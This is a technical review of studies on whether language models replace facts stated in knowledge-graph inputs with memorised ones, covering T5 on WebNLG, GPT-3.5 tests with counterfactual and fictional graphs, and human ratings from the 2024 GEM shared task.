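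Research on how language models rate sentences suggests that it matters whether an event is impossible or just unlikely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) swapped the participants in simple events, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". The models consistently gave the possible version a higher probability, but they favoured the likelier version less consistently when both were possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that models don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones, and warns that they may favour a word just because it is related to the rest of the sentence.

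The oddness weakens the Amarillo correction as evidence of a stored fact, since a general sense of what sounds possible could have produced it. But it strengthens the evidence that the ordered model usually follows its input, because that model wrote "Berlin's capital is Germany" even though the sentence is both false and unnatural.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, dealt with this problem when they built a larger test of reading direction, with 1,240 triples and 17 relations. They kept only relations that make sense both ways round but mean different things, such as "parent of", "influenced by" and one athlete beating another. They excluded "native language" because a language can't have a native language, so the types of the two entities are enough to show the direction. Reversed capitals would be excluded for the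 same reason. But the rule applies to relations, not single triples, so the direction of some triples can still be guessed. One of their examples is a sword that has a hilt as a part, and few people would need a graph to get that the right way round.

In their test, the model chooses between two readings of a new triple instead of writing a text. The instructions redefine the relation, for instance by stating that (x, has part, y) means that y has a part called x. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the relation had its usual meaning, but only 22.7% of the time when the meaning was reversed. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model systematically chose the usual meaning over the one in its instructions. Qi and colleagues suspected that larger models rely more heavily on memorised patterns.

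This is also an override, but it differs from the Amarillo correction because the conflict is with the usual meaning of a relation, and many answers don't depend on any fact about particular entities. The relation's familiar name doesn't fully explain the errors. When the researchers called it "relation R", most models still scored around 50% or lower on the reversed definitions. GPT-4 also improved from below 20% to above 90% on one of the two tasks when given worked examples, a hint about the order and a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the test's design is now more useful than the scores.

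### What a proper measurement would need

Six inputs are too few to estimate how often the ordered model corrects a false fact. It corrected one, and if the six had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of correction would run from 0.4% to 64%. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the examples by hand to illustrate a point, so even that range overstates what they show about the rate. Estimating a rate of about 17% to within five percentage points would take a little over 200 randomly chosen facts.

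Those facts should come from relations whose subject and object have the same type, such as one person influencing another. The reversed sentence is then still good English, so only knowledge of the two people would lead a model to correct it. The experimenter should also check beforehand that the model has stored each fact, for example by asking for it without a graph, since a model can't override the input with a fact it lacks. Facts that appear in the fine-tuning data should be counted separately.

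Each fact should then appear in its true and its reversed form, alongside graphs with invented names. Three rates would be enough:

- f, the share of reversed graphs for which the model writes the true direction
- e, the share of true graphs for which it writes the false direction
- n, the share of graphs with invented names for which it reverses whatever the graph states

The error rate on invented names, n, shows how often the model gets a direction wrong when it has no fact to recall. So f − n measures how often memory overrides the input, and n − e measures how often memory prevents a mistake. If f were 12%, n 5% and e 2%, memory would cause seven errors per hundred reversed graphs and prevent three per hundred true ones. To count the errors, someone would have to read the texts or check them with a reliable program.

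The input format and model size also matter. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these examples with the neutral separators from the shuffling test, and ran them only on T5-small. Their best systems used explicit markers for head, relation and tail, which might make the direction harder to ignore. The much larger T5-large can store more facts that might override the graph, but it may also be better at reading it. Six examples from the smallest model can't show which effect is stronger.

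## Unfamiliar topics and relations: what pretraining adds when fine-tuning has not covered the facts

Ribeiro and colleagues tested only T5-small on the reversed facts. On true WebNLG graphs, they also tested larger models and reported separate results for seen and unseen categories. The table compares their BLEU scores with those of the best earlier system without pretraining, which Zhao, Walker and Chaturvedi published in 2020.

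| Model | Seen | Unseen | Gain on seen | Gain on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, no pretraining | 64.42 | 38.23 | – | – |
| BART-base | 62.74 | 41.53 | −1.68 | +3.30 |
| BART-large | 63.45 | 43.97 | −0.97 | +5.74 |
| T5-small | 65.05 | 45.37 | +0.63 | +7.14 |
| T5-base | 64.64 | 52.55 | +0.22 | +14.32 |
| T5-large | 64.71 | 53.67 | +0.29 | +15.44 |

T5-large beats the older system by 0.3 points on seen topics and by 15 on unseen ones. METEOR, a similar score that also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word, shows the same pattern. About 18,000 training examples were apparently enough for a model without pretraining to learn the seen topics well, so pretraining added little there.

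Model size also matters mainly on unseen topics. Going from T5-small to T5-base raises the score on unseen topics by 7 points and slightly lowers it on seen ones. But BART-large scores 8.6 points lower than T5-base on unseen topics, despite having nearly twice as many parameters. BART also had trouble answering questions from memory, so stored facts could explain the difference. The amount of pretraining text could also explain it, since T5 had several times as much.

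The comparison with the older system is also imperfect, because that system has a component for encoding the graph and so differs from T5 in more than pretraining. A T5 model trained on WebNLG from random weights would be a cleaner baseline.

### Wording, names and facts

Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that models do better on seen topics because fine-tuning has shown them how people express each relation. Their example of a relation missing from the training data is "party", in the triple (Abdul Taib Mahmud, party, Parti Bumiputera Sarawak). Pretraining could help with this triple in three ways:

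- Wording: the model has read enough about politics to turn "party" into "is a member of".
- Names: it has had practice at reproducing unusual strings of letters, including Malay ones.
- Facts: it has stored that this man belonged to this party.

Only the last of these three is recall, and it is the least necessary, because the triple already states the fact. Recall would mostly help the model work out what an unclear label means. A higher BLEU score could come from any of the three.

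Results on unseen categories can't separate the effect of recalled facts from other effects, because these categories are missing only from the fine-tuning data. DBpedia and much pretraining text both draw on Wikipedia, so a model may have learned as much about an "unseen" politician as about a "seen" astronaut during pretraining. The same problem affects the shuffling test, where performance fell more in unseen categories.

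A better test would use only politicians who are absent from the fine-tuning data. It would compare those who joined their party before April 2019, when T5's web text ends, with those who joined later, so the relation would be the same in both groups. If T5 made more mistakes on the later group, stored facts would be a likely reason, unless the earlier politicians' names were also much better known.

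### Relations that fine-tuning never covered

Kasner, Konstas and Dušek (2022), in *Mind the Labels*, studied wording by itself by using single triples, so the model had no larger graph to reconstruct. The triples came from Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO (a graph built on Wikidata). Native English speakers wrote a sentence for each triple. They could look up a description of each relation, but the researchers still rejected 27% of the sentences as wrong, meaningless or badly garbled. The resulting dataset, Rel2Text, has 4,097 triples covering 1,522 relations.

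The researchers fine-tuned BART-base separately on three datasets: Rel2Text, WebNLG (411 relations) and KELM (11 million examples with model-written texts). None of the three contained the test relations, and the researchers also removed near-synonyms. Another model then estimated the probability of entailment between each output and the human sentence, meaning that one follows from the other. The average probability was 91.9% after training on Rel2Text, 89.4% after WebNLG and 90.8% after KELM.

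These figures overstate the models' performance, because a baseline that only printed the three labels in a row reached 91.2%. A model can evidently score well by repeating the label, whether or not it has found the right way to express it. A stricter manual check of 100 outputs from each model found semantic errors in 24 or 25 outputs per model.

Many of the errors involved unclear inputs. The annotators marked 36 of the 100 triples as having an unclear label, a wording that depends on the entities, or both. The model trained on WebNLG made semantic errors on 19 of those 36 and on 6 of the other 64. For (General Motors Epsilon platform, vehicle, Cadillac XTS), it wrote that the platform "is a vehicle similar to the Cadillac XTS", but the car is built on the platform. A model that had stored this fact could have used it to interpret the label, but this model did not.

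Descriptions of the relations didn't help much either. Adding them to the input changed the average entailment only from 91.85% to 91.88%.

### Guessing the relation from the names

Kasner and colleagues also hid the relation in both training and testing, so the input contained only two names, which comes closer to a test of recall. The model made semantic errors in 78 of 100 outputs, though nearly all of its sentences were fluent. It described "The Fight Before Christmas", an episode of *The Simpsons*, as a parody of *The Simpsons*. Given the Landwasser Viaduct and limestone, the viaduct's material, it wrote "Landwasser Viaduct crosses Limestone".

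Viaducts cross things, so the model seems to have guessed the relation from the type of the first entity. But the count of 78 may understate what the model had stored, because two entities can have several true relations. For example, given a Moroccan athlete and Morocco, the model wrote that she was born there, which may be true, but the hidden relation was the country she plays for. BART-base is also a small model, and many of the entities are obscure.

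In another version, the researchers hid the relations only during fine-tuning and showed them in the test. Average entailment rose from 57.3% to 82.6%, and the estimated probability of a contradiction fell from 17.6% to 5.9%. The fine-tuning data contained no relation labels, so this model's ability to use them must come from pretraining. This makes wording a good candidate for explaining part of T5's gain on unseen topics. Some of the improvement may again come from merely repeating the label.

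The BLEU scores from this experiment give reason for caution about the whole comparison. The model that was never shown a relation scored 42.5, slightly higher than the model trained on WebNLG, which scored 42.0. Yet the WebNLG model was shown every relation and made a third as many semantic errors. The higher-scoring model had been trained on Rel2Text, so its sentences resembled the references, and in such short sentences the copied names account for much of the overlap.

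### New relations or more rewriting

Keymanesh, Benton and Dredze (2022), in *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?*, fine-tuned T5-large on DART, a dataset that includes WebNLG and has 4,221 relations in its training set. The model scored 48.4 BLEU on test examples with at least one relation seen in training and 43.5 on those with none, of which there were only 271. The researchers describe this as a significant drop, though it is less than half the 11-point drop on WebNLG. Possible reasons for the difference are that DART's training set covers many more relations and that WebNLG's unseen categories also bring new names. The METEOR score didn't fall, so T5 may have expressed many of the new relations correctly in words that the references didn't use.

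The difference was much larger when the researchers sorted the examples by how closely the reference resembled the triples. T5-large scored 70.5 BLEU on the most similar tenth and 38.3 on the least similar. Even a faithful model would score lower on the least similar examples, because copying the labels no longer matches the reference. Some of these references also contain information that the triples don't support.

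The study's other model, GPT-2 XL, helps test whether recall matters because its pretraining text excluded Wikipedia. Keymanesh and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a short prompt. GPT-2 XL then scored 33.6 with familiar relations and 29.9 with new ones, a drop no larger than T5's. If T5 were using facts from Wikipedia to interpret new relations, one might expect GPT-2 XL to lose more. This is only weak evidence that T5 wasn't doing so, because other websites repeat many of the same facts and the two models were adapted very differently.

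### Unfamiliar names

These models can misspell a name even when they only have to copy it from the input. One triple in Rel2Text links the Kalatungan Mountain Range to its highest peak, Mount Kalatungan. Kasner and colleagues print the outputs of six versions of BART for this triple, and all six misspell the name at least once, with variants such as "Kalatunan" and "Kalatunagan". A model that had often seen the name in pretraining would probably spell it correctly, so familiarity with names can improve a text even if the model has stored no facts about the things they refer to.

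Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, measured the effects of new names and new topics separately. They tested a Russian T5-type model, fine-tuned on WebNLG, which also received Russian versions of the labels where available. It scored 53.7 BLEU on the seen test set, 23.6 on graphs with familiar topics but new names, and 24.6 on new topics, so new names alone lowered the score about as much as a new topic did. In graphs from KELM, adding new relations to new names lowered the score only from 17.7 to 16.1.

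The test set with new names doesn't seem much harder in itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model that the researchers prompted with similar Russian examples, scored 32.2 on the seen set and 30.1 on the set with new names.

The problem is less severe in English than this result suggests, because a Russian text needs names in Cyrillic with the right case endings, so the model has to convert them as well as copy them. Without the Russian labels, the fine-tuned model scored only 24.6 even on the seen set. The researchers found Russian labels for just 41% of the names and relations in the new-names set, which probably explains part of the drop.

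These studies suggest that much of T5's 15-point gain could come from better wording and better handling of names. None of them measures how much each adds or rules out that stored facts also contribute.

### Test texts in the pretraining data

Pretraining can also raise a model's score if the pretraining data include the test set, which is possible because WebNLG's graphs and reference texts are online. This is called contamination, and it is different from remembering facts.

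A model that has memorised a reference from the test set can score 100 by reproducing it. A model that has stored only the fact may word it differently and score much lower, even though both texts are correct. Memorising the reference raises the score only on that benchmark, but a stored fact can affect the text generated from any graph about the same entities.

When an experimenter changes a test graph, it is hard to tell whether the model is using a stored fact or repeating the old reference text. For example, if the graph now gives Milan as the capital of Italy, the model may still write "Rome is the capital of Italy" for either reason.

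Leakage of the test references into T5's pretraining data probably doesn't explain its gain on unseen topics. If T5 had memorised the references, its score should have risen on the seen half of the test set too, unless only the unseen half had leaked. Leakage is a greater risk for recent language models, which train on far more of the web.

Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*, looked for signs of it by comparing Llama 3.1 with Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. They gave the models worked examples and tested them in Russian, on the public WebNLG test set and on 472 new graphs about topics such as airlines, chemicals and diseases. These are the BLEU scores:

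| Model | Public WebNLG test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.9 | 27.8 |

At both sizes, Llama is ahead of Qwen on the public set and behind it on the new one. Song and colleagues infer that Llama had probably memorised part of the Russian test set. That is possible, but Qwen may instead be better at writing about chemicals and diseases in Russian. The gap between the two families also shifts by only 2.4 points for the smaller models and 3.6 for the larger ones. The comparison doesn't show Llama reproducing any reference.

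In English, the prompted models scored slightly higher on the new graphs than on the public ones. The researchers attribute this to very long names, such as codes for chemical structures, because a model that copies one exactly matches many word sequences in the reference text. The new references may also favour prompted models, since a prompted language model drafted them and a native speaker then corrected them.

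Nikiforovskaya and colleagues also suspect leakage, because among their unseen test sets Llama scored highest on the two taken from WebNLG. A simpler explanation is that those two sets have almost three references per graph while the others have one, which gives an output more chances to match. Their results also provide some evidence against a large leakage effect. With randomly chosen examples, Llama scored 16.9 on the public Russian test set and about 25 on the two WebNLG sets whose Russian texts were not online.

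A more direct check would be to give a model the first half of a reference and see whether it produces the rest. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the model had memorised the reference, since models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having trained on that exact text. New references for the old graphs would better distinguish memorised references from memorised facts. If different people wrote them under the original WebNLG instructions, a model that had memorised the old references would lose its advantage, while one that relied on stored facts would do about equally well on both sets.

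## Real, wrong and invented names: the GPT-3.5 test of 2023

Axelsson and Skantze tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, on the 2020 WebNLG test set. Without fine-tuning, it came fifth of 17 systems by METEOR, scoring 0.409 against the winner's 0.417. But OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, so it might already have seen the test set. The researchers therefore collected new graphs from Wikidata. They also made false and invented versions of each one to test whether a graph's truth affects how well the model verbalises it.

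Axelsson's doctoral thesis *Adaptive Robot Presenters* (2023), on robots that adapt a talk to their audience, presents the three-way comparison as a new evaluation method. These robots store the content of the talk in a knowledge graph, so if the language model departs from the graph, the robot tells its audience something other than that content.

### Three versions of one graph

Each original graph has seven triples centred on a person, the same number as the largest graphs in WebNLG. The researchers sampled the graphs at random, using only relations from a hand-made list of 184 that often apply to people. In a small example from the paper, Georgina Cassar's sport is rhythmic gymnastics, she took part in the 2010 Commonwealth Games, and she was born on September 9th, 1993.

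They then made two copies of each graph, keeping the relations and the shape but changing the entities. For the counterfactual copy, they replaced each entity with a random one of the same Wikidata class, such as another person or another sport. For the fictional copy, they asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to invent examples of each class for a short story, with names that nobody would recognise. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the same design with a single triple:

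- Factual: (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961)
- Counterfactual: (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961)
- Fictional: (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397)

A false birth year still makes a normal English sentence, unlike the reversed capitals. The fictional graphs provide a baseline of invented names, which the T5 tests lacked.

Random swaps can also produce biographies with impossible dates, and a model might drop or change such a date without remembering anything about the person. To reduce this problem, the researchers sorted the dates so that the earliest in the original graph corresponded to the earliest in the altered one. Sorting couldn't fix dates inside names, so one counterfactual person was born in 1975 and competed in a 1970 sporting event. The researchers also had to regenerate the data once after finding statements about people connected to the Holocaust that readers could have taken for Holocaust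 denial.

However, the swaps don't guarantee a context-memory conflict. A random person from Wikidata is usually much less famous than Lady Gaga, and Axelsson and Skantze didn't test what the model had memorised about each one. The counterfactual condition therefore mixes facts that contradict the model's memory with false facts that, like the fictional ones, contradict nothing it has memorised.

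### Seven facts in one sentence

The model received no worked examples. Its general instructions limited it to a single sentence without semicolons. The first prompt was to turn one triple into a sentence, and the second was to insert the other six. Both prompts prohibited adding other information, and the second also required the text to be as short as possible. Fitting seven facts into one short sentence is hard even when they are true, and these instructions may have encouraged omissions.

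In a pilot, both the model and human raters often confused the direction of the relations "mother", "father", "child" and "godparent", so the researchers relabelled them "has mother" and so on before the test. This supports the suspicion that some of T5's apparent corrections came from labels that people also found ambiguous.

For every triple, an annotator then decided whether the text states the fact, leaves it out, or states something that goes against it. Axelsson and Skantze call the last of these "hallucinated", but "contradicted" is clearer here because the category doesn't include extra information. Each condition had 70 graphs and so 490 triples:

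| Version | Stated | Omitted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 (96.1%) | 2 (0.4%) | 17 (3.5%) |
| Counterfactual | 470 (95.9%) | 8 (1.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Fictional | 468 (95.5%) | 13 (2.7%) | 9 (1.8%) |

The model stated almost the same number of facts correctly in all three conditions, but the kinds of error it made differed. A chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if the condition made no difference, gave p = .0328 for the whole table. Omissions account for about three quarters of the test statistic.

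Axelsson and Skantze then ran nine narrower tests, comparing each pair of conditions on each pair of outcomes. Because nine tests make a false positive more likely, they lowered the significance threshold from .05 to about .0056. Two differences were significant, both between factual and fictional graphs. The model omitted more of the fictional facts, relative to those it stated (p = .00465). Omissions also made up 13 of the 22 errors on fictional graphs but only 2 of the 19 on factual ones (p = .00128). No comparison involving counterfactual graphs was significant, nor was any comparison of contradicted facts with correctly stated ones.

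### Few contradictions where memory should cause them

If the model often overrode its input with stored facts, its texts for the counterfactual graphs should contain the most contradictions. They contained 12, compared with 17 for the factual graphs. Even if all 12 were silent corrections, the model would have corrected only one false triple in 40. Some were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model also contradicted 9 triples about invented people, for whom it had no facts to recall. Subtracting those 9 from the 12 leaves 3 of the 490 false triples.

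The paper gives only totals for the contradictions, so it doesn't show whether any of the 12 texts contained the true value. A small effect of memory also remains possible, because the 95% confidence interval for counterfactual graphs compared with factual ones runs from 3.1 percentage points fewer contradictions to 1.1 points more. The test is therefore good evidence that this model doesn't often override the input, but it could easily have missed overrides that occur once in every few hundred triples.

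True graphs had the most contradictions, but chance is enough to explain the ordering of 17, 12 and 9. A chi-square test on the contradictions alone gives p of about .27, so the ordering may well not recur in a new sample. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that true graphs can also conflict with memory, when Wikidata is wrong or the model has stored a mistake. Another is that the model may combine familiar facts more freely, which gives it more chances to connect them wrongly.

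In two counterfactual texts, the model marked odd facts as surprising instead of correcting them. One says that a person's paintings hang in a gallery "despite" that person being a pharaoh, and the other that someone wrote in Russian "despite" being depicted in Botticelli's *Primavera*. The model had evidently learned something that made these combinations unusual, and this affected its wording, but it kept the facts from the graph. General knowledge about pharaohs would be enough to explain the first "despite", without any stored fact about the person.

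### Why invented facts went missing more often

Memory more plausibly affected the omissions, by helping the model include familiar material. The model left out 2 factual triples and 13 fictional ones, so a fact may be easier to fit into the sentence when the model knows it, or just knows the names in it. Conflict with memory can't explain this difference, because nothing the model has stored contradicts an invented fact. Conflict might explain some of the 8 omissions from counterfactual graphs, but the fictional graphs had more omissions without it.

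The facts in a true graph also fit together in a way that random replacements don't. It is easy to write a sentence about a gymnast who competes at the Commonwealth Games. If random swaps turn the sport into chess and the games into a film festival, even a writer who knows nothing about the person will find the facts harder to join. Invented names have the same problem, because GPT-3 produced them separately for each class rather than as details of one person's life.

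A more controlled version could swap facts between similar people, for example by giving one gymnast's birthplace, club and competitions to another gymnast of the same age and country. The false graphs would then be about as coherent as the true ones, and their names would be about as familiar. If the model still omitted or contradicted more of the facts in the false graphs, and only for people it could describe correctly without a graph, stored facts would be the likely cause.

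### How far the authors' conclusion holds

Axelsson and Skantze conclude that the model's knowledge of the information affects how likely it is to misstate or leave out a fact. In their abstract, they report a "significant connection" between what the model already knows and the quality of its text.

The data support the part of the claim about omitting facts, at least for factual and fictional graphs. Support for the part about misstating facts is much weaker, because the differences in contradictions alone are not significant and run in the opposite direction to what we would expect if knowledge protected against mistakes. The researchers also didn't measure the model's knowledge directly. They varied whether the facts were true and whether the names were real, which are only rough proxies for what the model had stored.

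Human raters scored the texts for grammar and coherence. Average coherence was 72.0% for factual graphs, 69.7% for counterfactual ones and 67.6% for fictional ones. The overall difference in coherence was significant (p = .0363), but the difference in grammar was not. The paper also reports p < .0001 for factual against counterfactual texts, which is hard to reconcile with the much weaker overall result, since a test of all three conditions should detect a difference that strong between two of them. A text that places a pharaoh's paintings in a gallery may also seem incoherent because the graph is strange, even if the model verbalised it perfectly.

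The researchers also checked whether each text contained information beyond the seven triples. They found such additions in 12 of the 70 factual texts (17%), 10 of the counterfactual ones (14%) and 9 of the fictional ones (13%). These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .798). The appendix lists only seven additions for the fictional graphs, but using that number wouldn't make the differences significant either. One addition, that the person "was survived by" a relative, appears in all three conditions. The model can't have remembered this about an invented person, so it is more likely a stock phrase from biographies and obituaries.

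### Checking the triples by hand

The researchers had originally paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge the triples. Three people rated each text, but their agreement was close to what chance alone would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.016. Kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement C that would occur by chance:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

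Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the items belong to one category. That could apply here. If the workers had used the three categories in the same proportions as the researchers later did, with about 96% of triples marked as stated, chance agreement would be 92%. A kappa of 0.016 would then mean they agreed 92.1% of the time.

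Such a result would still be useless for this test, which depends entirely on the few triples that the model got wrong. A kappa near zero means the workers hardly agreed on which triples those were. Axelsson and Skantze therefore discarded these judgements and annotated all 1,470 triples themselves. They report no agreement score for their own annotation, and they almost certainly knew which graphs had invented names. But they considered most of the decisions objective, and checking whether a sentence contains a date, for example, leaves little room for opinion.

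Using a language model as the annotator could have introduced a more serious bias. *OSU CompLing at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text task* (Allen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check English texts from the three kinds of graph. Its judgements matched a human annotator's on 90% of the factual and fictional texts but only 80% of the counterfactual ones. GPT-4 rejected a sentence that faithfully expressed a triple placing Chicago in Linn County, Oregon, because Chicago is in Illinois. Such a bias would inflate the error count for counterfactual texts, where researchers expect memorised facts to cause errors.

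### Small counts from one model

The table contains only 61 errors, so a few different decisions by the annotators could change the result. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better than chi-square, gives a p-value of about .007 for the comparison of 13 omissions with 2, just above the significance threshold of .0056.

The tests also treat the 490 triples in each condition as independent, although they come from only 70 texts. A single faulty sentence may omit several facts, so the 13 omissions could come from 13 different texts or from only three or four. If they came from three or four, the evidence would be much weaker than the p-values suggest. A better test would compare the three versions of each graph and count each graph as one unit.

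Axelsson and Skantze used gpt-3.5-turbo to represent large language models in general, and thought that differences between true and false graphs might persist as models grew. One model with one set of prompts can't establish that, and this model is long out of date. Later studies have still reused their design. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) adopted it to compare competing systems, and Kochelka and colleagues used it on nine newer models, which they also asked to judge whether each graph was true.

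## The 2024 GEM shared task: comparing language models with a program that remembers nothing

Axelsson and Skantze tested only one model, so they couldn't tell how much a strange graph lowers text quality for reasons unrelated to memory. The 2024 GEM shared task lets us estimate this. GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) is a research initiative that compares text-generating systems, and a shared task is a competition in which teams run their own systems on the same inputs. Seven systems wrote English texts from factual, counterfactual and fictional graphs. Six contain pretrained language models, while the seventh consists of hand-written rules and stores no facts about anybody. Sedoc and colleagues published the human ratings in October 2025.

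### The graphs and the raters

About half of the graphs came from the 2020 WebNLG test set, which draws on DBpedia. For the other half, Mille and colleagues collected 1,800 new graphs from Wikidata about randomly chosen people. These use 74 relations, 17 of which have a direct equivalent in DBpedia, and almost none of their entities occur in WebNLG. The organisers made counterfactual and fictional versions of every graph using Axelsson and Skantze's method. *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Mille, Sabry and Belz, 2024) gives an example in which the Kenyan runner Ezekiel Kemboi and the Ukrainian politician Oleksandr Turchynov become the directors of *The Haunted Castle*.

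For the human evaluation, the organisers drew 180 graphs from each of the six sets, 30 of each size from two to seven triples. At least two people rated each text on four scales from 1 to 7. No-Omissions measures whether the text contains all the information in the graph, and No-Additions whether it contains only that information. The other two scales, grammaticality and fluency, don't depend on the graph.

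A silent correction should lower both content scores. If the graph gives Lady Gaga's birth year as 1961 and the text gives 1986, the text omits one piece of information and adds another.

These raters agreed with each other far more than the workers whose judgements Axelsson and Skantze had to discard. To qualify, candidates had to rate five texts, four of which contained deliberate errors, and only 15% of the English candidates passed. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67 for No-Additions and 0.64 for No-Omissions. It was lower for grammaticality (0.47) and fluency (0.43).

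### Six systems with language models and one without

| System | How it writes English text |
|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompts Mixtral 8x7B with WebNLG examples that use similar relations, and falls back on a second model, Command-R |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Splits the graph into groups of up to three triples, verbalises each with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and joins the results with an unmodified Mistral 7B |
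| DCU-NLG-PBN | Uses a fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
| OSU-CompLing | Uses Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on texts that GPT-4 wrote for all three kinds of graph |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Writes a text with hand-written rules, then rewrites it with a fine-tuned T5-base |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Orders and groups the triples with a fine-tuned Flan-T5, then prompts GPT-4 to write the text |
| RDFpyrealb | Uses hand-written rules only |

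DCU-NLG-Small uses T5, and DCU-ADAPT-modPB uses Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on instructions. Neither system uses its T5 model to turn a graph directly into the final text, so the competition doesn't repeat the tests of 2020. DCU-ADAPT-modPB entered only the DBpedia half, so it isn't included in scores that combine both halves.

*pyrealb at the GEM'24 Data-to-text Task* (Lapalme, 2024) describes RDFpyrealb as a symbolic system that runs quickly on a standard laptop. It continues the approach of Lapalme's system for the 2020 WebNLG competition, which grouped the triples by subject and turned each group into sentences with hand-written templates (*RDFjsRealB*). In the 2024 program, each relation supplies a verb phrase, and the labels of the subject and object go into the sentence almost unchanged. The program then merges sentences that share a subject or a relation.

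Lapalme had to know what the relations mean to write the rules, but the rules contain no facts about particular people or places, so the program treats Lady Gaga and an invented person the same way. Since all three versions of a graph contain the same relations, it should make about the same number of content errors on each. If raters still give its counterfactual texts lower scores, the likely reason is the odd content or their reaction to it.

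### Subtracting the effect of odd content

These are the human No-Additions scores, averaged over the DBpedia and Wikidata graphs. The last column subtracts RDFpyrealb's drop from each system's own.

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Drop, factual to counterfactual | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
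| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 0.08 | – |

For SaarLST, the calculation is:

(5.88 − 5.33) − (5.27 − 5.19) = 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47

If odd content lowers both systems' ratings equally, it explains 0.08 points of SaarLST's drop, and something about the language models must explain the other 0.47. Memory could be the cause, but the subtraction doesn't rule out other causes.

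Sedoc and colleagues tested differences between systems, not between versions, but their results give a rough idea of the noise. On counterfactual graphs, a gap of 0.24 between two systems was significant, but a gap of 0.21 was not. RDFpyrealb's drop of 0.08 could therefore easily be due to chance. A remaining drop is the difference between two differences, so it is about 1.4 times as uncertain, and anything below roughly 0.3 is doubtful. DipInfo-UniTo's remaining drop of 0.20 could therefore be noise, but the other four probably aren't.

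If conflicts with memory caused the drops, scores should recover on fictional graphs, because the models have no stored facts about invented people. SaarLST's score recovers almost completely, and those of DCU-NLG-PBN and DCU-NLG-Small partly recover. But DipInfo-UniTo and OSU-CompLing score even lower on fictional graphs than on counterfactual ones. Unfamiliar names seem to be at least as much of a problem for those two systems as false facts.

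DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the system with GPT-4, resembles SaarLST. On the DBpedia graphs, it scored 5.82 for No-Additions on factual inputs, 5.29 on counterfactual ones and 5.73 on fictional ones. RDFpyrealb scored 5.41 on both factual and counterfactual inputs and 5.60 on fictional ones. Since its score did not change between factual and counterfactual inputs, subtracting its change leaves DCU-ADAPT-modPB's full drop of 0.53.

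### Omissions and grammar

The No-Omissions scores changed less. The table also gives the grammaticality scores, which provide a check on the subtraction.

| System | No-Omissions: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Grammaticality: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.95 | 6.18 | 5.95 | 5.99 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 6.07 | 5.81 | 5.68 |
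| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.48 | 5.33 | 5.48 | 6.06 | 5.67 | 5.65 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.99 | 4.74 | 4.47 | 5.54 | 4.97 | 4.94 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.38 | 5.26 | 4.91 | 5.11 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.54 | 4.32 | 4.38 | 4.62 |

On counterfactual graphs, subtracting RDFpyrealb's 0.03 drop in No-Omissions from the other systems' drops leaves between 0.02 for DipInfo-UniTo and 0.27 for DCU-NLG-Small. SaarLST's remaining drop is 0.24, about half its remaining drop in No-Additions. If the models had often replaced false facts with true ones, the two scores would probably have fallen by more similar amounts.

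The grammar scores are a bigger problem for an explanation based on memory. A stored fact can make a text unfaithful, but it shouldn't make it ungrammatical. Yet every system with a language model lost between 0.23 and 0.57 points for grammar on counterfactual graphs, while RDFpyrealb gained 0.06. Subtracting RDFpyrealb's change, as before, gives an average drop of 0.42 for grammar, slightly more than the 0.37 for No-Additions. Since the subtraction gives such a large drop where memory shouldn't matter, it can't show that memory caused the drop in No-Additions.

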